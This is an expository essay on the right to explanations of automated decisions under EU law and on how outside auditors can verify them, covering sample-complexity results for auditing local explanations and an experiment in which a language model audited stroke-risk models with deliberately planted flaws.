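European Union law gives some people a right to an explanation of an automated decision, so an outsider could realistically collect such explanations. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on case C-203/22, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.

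Handing over the algorithm does not meet this duty, and according to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss site on data law, neither does a detailed description of every step. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed. The lender could tell the young debtor that it used income, debt and age, and that low debt would have secured the loan. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

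Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, people also have the right to ask an organisation that used a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, but only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

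Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it may be of little use for now. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. It kept the general starting date, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms, but postponed the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. For systems already in use by then, the Act's high-risk provisions will generally apply only if the design later changes significantly. On a plain reading, someone refused a loan in December 2026 would have to rely on the GDPR, which may also change. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported in October 2026 that member states had agreed on a position for negotiations to amend the GDPR.

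Neither right gives applicants a way to check whether an explanation is true. A provider controls both the classifier and the explanations, so a dishonest one can produce misleading explanations. One applicant with one decision can do little about this, but many applicants could pool what they received.

### Auditing a sample of decisions and explanations

In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculated how much data an outside auditor would need to verify a provider's explanations. The auditor receives a random sample of inputs, with the classifier's decision and the provider's explanation for each, but cannot choose the inputs or look inside the classifier.

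In this framework, a local explanation of an input x consists of a neighbourhood R(x) and a simple classifier s that should match the black box b inside R(x). An anchor fits this definition directly because it states a region and gives one class for all of it. LIME and gradient methods fit it less well because they imply a linear classifier near x but usually do not state where the neighbourhood ends, which an auditor would need to know.

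The local loss of an explanation is the share of its neighbourhood that it gets wrong:

L(x) = P( s(z) ≠ b(z), given that z is in R(x) ).

Here z is a random input from the population. The auditor chooses a threshold γ, such as 10 per cent, and tries to estimate the share of explanations whose local loss is at least γ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg preferred this share to the average loss because a few terrible explanations can produce the same average as many mediocre ones.

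A provider could make the local loss zero by shrinking every neighbourhood to a single input, but the explanation would then only repeat the decision. The size of the neighbourhoods therefore matters too, and locality (λ) measures it as the smallest share of the population in any of the explainer's neighbourhoods.

Suppose the lender explains its decisions with four rules:

| Explanation | Share of applicants it covers |
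|---|---|
| Stable income and age 25 or over: approved | 47% |
| Stable income and low debt: approved | 45% |
| No stable income: refused | 40% |
| High debt and under 25: refused | 5–12% |

The last figure depends on how many young applicants without a stable income have high debt. Locality is therefore at least 5 per cent, so an auditor with 1,000 decisions would expect at least 50 in the smallest neighbourhood, which is enough to check the rules.

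The auditor could also catch a false rule. Suppose the lender said it refused everyone with high debt. The classifier approves 100 older applicants who have high debt and a stable income, so the rule would have a local loss of 18 to 67 per cent, depending on how many applicants without a stable income also have high debt. If the auditor checked 29 random decisions, they would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one of these approvals.

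An explanation is much harder to check when it applies to very few people. Suppose a rule has 20 conditions, and half of all applicants meet each one independently of the others. Only about one applicant in a million would meet them all. The auditor would probably never see a second applicant the explanation applied to, and so could not test it.

### How the data requirement grows

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that the number of decisions an auditor needs can grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ. Their result allows two kinds of imprecision. The auditor may misjudge explanations whose loss is within a fraction ε₁ of the threshold, and the reported share may be wrong by up to ε₂. Let ε be the larger of these tolerances. For any auditor and any small λ, there is a classifier and an explainer for which the auditor has at least a one-in-three chance of failing if the number of decisions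 is no more than

c / (ε λ^(1 − kε)),

where c and k are constants. When ε is small, the exponent is close to 1.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose everyone in a neighbourhood gets the same explanation, and consider two situations:

- every explanation is wrong for 20 per cent of its neighbourhood;
- half the explanations are perfect, and the other half are wrong for 40 per cent of their neighbourhoods.

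With a threshold of 30 per cent, no explanations are unacceptable in the first situation, but half are in the second. An auditor who sees one decision from each neighbourhood will find that about 20 per cent contradict the explanation in both situations. Collecting single decisions from more neighbourhoods will not distinguish the two situations. The auditor needs at least two decisions from the same neighbourhood. Two such decisions will both contradict the explanation 4 per cent of the time in the first situation (0.2 × 0.2) and 8 per cent of the time in the second (half of 0.4 × 0.4).

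The full proof makes the two situations harder to distinguish. It uses two lists of 2m error rates and gives each neighbourhood a random rate from one of them. In one list, half the rates are above the threshold, and in the other, one more than half are. The two lists have equal sums, equal sums of squares, and so on up to the power 2m − 1. As a result, any pattern of fewer than 2m decisions from one neighbourhood is equally likely under both lists. The number m is roughly proportional to 1/ε, so a more precise audit needs more decisions from the same neighbourhood.

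This also explains the exponent. A random sample needs only about √(1/λ) decisions before two are likely to share a neighbourhood, for the same reason that a small group of people often includes two with the same birthday. For 2m decisions to probably share one, the sample needs on the order of 1/λ^(1 − 1/(2m)) decisions, which approaches 1/λ as m grows.

The researchers also describe an auditor that succeeds when λ is large enough. It divides the sample in two. For each explanation in the first part, it finds the decisions in the second part that fall in the same neighbourhood and counts how many the explanation gets wrong. It skips explanations with too few matching decisions, then reports the share of the rest with an error rate above γ. Apart from logarithmic factors, it needs at most about

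1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

decisions. The first term covers the explanations to check, and the second covers the decisions to check them against. Halving λ doubles the second term.

The lower bound is a worst case, showing that some classifiers and explainers defeat every auditor, not that all explainers with small neighbourhoods do. The explainer in the proof is also crude, since it gives the same class to every input, including inputs the classifier put in the other class. Locality can also exaggerate the problem, because one tiny neighbourhood is enough to make λ small. An auditor could still check the explanations with large neighbourhoods and list the rest, which remain hard to check, as unverified.

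The proof also requires at least one feature that varies more or less continuously. The loan classifier's three yes-or-no features don't meet this condition. A neighbourhood cannot be smaller than the group of applicants who share all three answers, which limits how low λ can fall.

### The concentric spheres

An explainer could make auditing easier by using larger neighbourhoods, but its explanations might then be less accurate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed an example in which a linear explanation cannot be both accurate and widely applicable. The inputs lie on three concentric spheres in d-dimensional space, with a third of the data on each. The classifier puts the inner and outer spheres in one class and the middle sphere in the other.

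Take an input on the outer sphere and explain it with a linear classifier that applies inside a ball. The researchers proved that at least one of two things must be true:

- the explanation is wrong for at least one sixth of the data in the ball;
- the ball contains at most 3^(1 − d) of all the data.

With 10 dimensions, 3^(1 − 10) is 1/19,683, or about 0.005 per cent. An auditor would need nearly 20,000 decisions to expect one in the ball, and about two million to expect 100. With 20 dimensions, the auditor would need more than a billion decisions to expect even one. The proof assumes at least five dimensions.

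The one sixth comes from the curvature of the spheres. A ball that holds more than 3^(1 − d) of the data must contain a large cap of the middle sphere and the matching cap of a neighbouring sphere. Each point on the middle cap has a partner in the opposite class, directly above or below it on the other cap. A linear classifier's boundary is flat, so it can pass between the partners in at most a third of the pairs. The classifier gets at least one point wrong in each of the remaining pairs, so its error rate on the two caps is at least one third. The caps hold at least half the data in the ball, so the error rate on the whole ball is at least one sixth.

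The spheres are extremely close together. In 10 dimensions, if the middle one has a radius of 1, the outer sphere is about 3 millionths further out and the inner one about 3 hundred-billionths further in. Few real datasets are likely to have classes packed like this. The example proves that tiny neighbourhoods are sometimes unavoidable, but it does not show how often this happens.

For real explainers, the researchers offer an argument but no measurements. They argue that a map of the pixels that influenced the classification of one photograph is so specific that the linear classifier it implies would probably fail on almost every other natural image. They accept that anchors can be auditable for tables with few features. So their claim that groups of users can never audit explanations is too strong in general, though it is plausible for images and other data with very many features.

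### What this kind of audit leaves out

The framework does not cover Shapley values, because it is unclear what neighbourhood or local classifier they correspond to. The young debtor's value of −1/2 for high debt does not translate into a definite claim about how the classifier treats similar applicants, so an auditor has no local loss to estimate, and Shapley values are no easier to audit than the explanations the framework covers.

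A low local loss is also not sufficient for trust. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call it a necessary condition, since an explanation can match the decisions and still mislead in some other way. For example, if the lender explained every decision by the home-ownership rule, under which it approves home owners and refuses everyone else, the neighbourhood would be the whole population and the local loss would be 1 per cent. The explanation would pass easily, even though the classifier does not use home ownership. To detect this, an auditor would need two applications that differ only in home ownership, and a random sample may not contain such a pair.

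### When the auditor chooses the queries

An auditor who can submit inputs can create 100 inside a neighbourhood and query the classifier on all of them, even if only one real applicant in 20,000 would fall there. But local loss weights inputs by how often they occur, so the auditor needs to create realistic ones. In the spheres example, points scattered at random through the ball would miss all three spheres.

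*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies how much explanations help an auditor who chooses the queries. The auditor wants to know whether a classifier is sensitive to a particular feature, such as whether a lender's decisions depend on postcode. Without explanations, the auditor can query random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If the feature changes the decision in 1 per cent of pairs, about 300 pairs give a 95 per cent chance of finding one, by the 3/n rule.

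With a linear classifier, one counterfactual explanation can replace all these queries. The shortest path from an input to the other class is perpendicular to the boundary, so the change in each feature is proportional to its weight. If the closest counterfactual leaves postcode unchanged, postcode has zero weight and the classifier ignores it.

This works only if the features can vary continuously. The young debtor's closest counterfactual changes only debt or only age, so an auditor who applied the same reasoning would wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores income.

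Other explanations save fewer queries. In experiments on standard datasets, anchors reduced the number of queries considerably. In the worst case they do not help at all, because a truthful anchor may cover only inputs whose class the auditor could already infer. For decision trees, Yadav and colleagues used the path through the tree as the explanation, and the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of nodes in the worst case. The loan classifier's tree is small, so an auditor would need at most three queries to find the age question. They could start with an applicant who has low debt and no stable income. That applicant's path contains only the income question. Changing income reveals the debt question, and then changing debt reveals the age question.

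These guarantees assume that the provider answers truthfully. An auditor can test part of this assumption by submitting a counterfactual and checking that the decision changes, but confirming that no closer counterfactual exists would take more work. The auditor also needs to know that the system answering the queries is the one that makes real decisions, and a basic check is to resubmit some past applications and compare the results with the original decisions.

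### An experiment with planted flaws

It is hard to measure how well an auditor does on a real model, because nobody has a complete list of the model's faults. Liu and Yang dealt with this by planting faults in their stroke models before GPT-6 Astra audited them. They started with eight clean models, covering four types of model and two outcomes: death within six months, and either death or dependency at six months. They trained them on 11,707 patients from the International Stroke Trial. They then made three flawed copies of each clean model, for a total of 32:

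- one copy underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients who met two or three conditions, such as being over a certain age;
- one reversed the effect of an established risk factor;
- one had a sudden step in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or number of hours since the stroke.

The subgroup flaws and the steps changed the log-odds by 1. A reduction of that size lowers a predicted risk from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent. Each subgroup contained 6 to 13 per cent of the patients.

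GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times without knowing which ones had planted flaws. It could write code that sent invented patients to the model and got predictions back, but it could not see the model's weights or any patient records. A typical audit took 16 minutes and 12 tool calls. The researchers fixed the rules for judging the answers before the first run, and a program applied them. For example, to get credit for finding a subgroup flaw, GPT-6 Astra had to report a subgroup that overlapped enough with the planted one and say that the model underestimated that subgroup's risk.

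It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96 per cent. All three failures were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the result is effectively based on 24 tests, with a 95 per cent interval of 80 to 99 per cent.

A script that used no language model found all 24 flaws. It had an advantage over GPT-6 Astra because the people who wrote it knew the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors. GPT-6 Astra had to rely on its own medical knowledge and decide how to search. Still, an auditor who already knows what to look for may not need a language model.

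### What planted flaws add to a fidelity score

GPT-6 Astra's surrogates had a mean R² of 0.976, but a score that high does not guarantee that a surrogate reproduces a particular flaw in the model. Suppose a model's log-odds have a variance of 2 across patients, and a flaw lowers them by 1 for 6 per cent of patients. A surrogate that copied everything except the flaw would have a mean squared error of 0.06, so its R² would still be 0.97. Planting a known flaw in the model lets an auditor test directly whether the surrogate reproduces it.

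Planting flaws also tests whether the auditor can identify them. A surrogate with 128 terms, the median in this experiment, may reproduce a flaw without anyone noticing it among the others. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, GPT-6 Astra put the planted flaw first on its list of problems.

The experiment also revealed many false or exaggerated alarms. GPT-6 Astra reported 1,132 problems, and the program could check 1,089 of them against the models. For most, the preset check required an average effect of at least 0.25 in log-odds. Sixty per cent failed. Liu and Yang later sorted the failures by cause:

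| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Real on average, but too small to pass | 412 | 38% |
| Held only for some patients | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Most of the failed reports therefore described something real. Many concerned small steps in two types of model whose predictions always move in steps. The 15 per cent that described something the researchers could not find are more worrying, although some may have been true of a very specific kind of patient.

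GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models. The first problem on the list passed the check in only 6 of those runs, and in 11 the researchers could not find it in the model. On a flawed model, the first problem listed was nearly always the planted flaw, but a user who doesn't know whether a model is flawed cannot rely on the order of the list. Liu and Yang recommend having a program check every report against the model before a person reads it, which requires only more queries.

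A report may describe a model correctly and still be wrong about patients. GPT-6 Astra also listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, such as two symptoms that together raised the risk more than expected. Only 11 per cent of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 per cent of randomly chosen pairs. Filtering the list against the training data raised this share to 33 per cent, close to the 30 per cent for relationships found by an ordinary statistical scan.

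### What the planted flaws left untested

The instructions did not mention planted flaws, but they listed three kinds of problem to look for, which matched the three kinds of planted flaw. The experiment therefore does not show whether GPT-6 Astra would find a kind of flaw that nobody had described. This is the most important limitation, because an outside auditor often doesn't know what is wrong with a classifier.

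The flaws were also large and artificial. GPT-6 Astra missed one, the smallest reversal, which suggests that it might miss more of the subtler flaws. Every planted subgroup contained at least 6 per cent of the patients, so the results are little evidence of whether it would find a fault confined to a rare combination of features. The trial data are public and much studied, so GPT-6 Astra may have been trained on them.

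The models returned log-odds, which probably helped too, because changing one fact about a patient immediately showed its effect, however small. If a lender's system returns only "approve" or "refuse", changing a feature has no visible effect unless it moves the applicant across the decision boundary. An auditor would need more queries, or would have to start with applicants close to the boundary.

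### Access to the classifier itself

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that checking explanations will require a third-party auditor with more access to the model, possibly including its full specification or training data, but they leave open how much access is needed. The stroke model results suggest that queries alone may be enough for some purposes. When Liu and Yang also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of the two clean neural networks, its surrogates had a mean R² of 0.951, compared with 0.947 without them.

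These networks had only 25 inputs and at most two small hidden layers, so queries could cover their behaviour fairly well. The weights might be more useful for a larger network, or for finding behaviour that appears only on rare inputs. Access to the weights made little difference to describing the two networks, but neither had a planted flaw, so the comparison did not test whether the weights would help an auditor find a fault.
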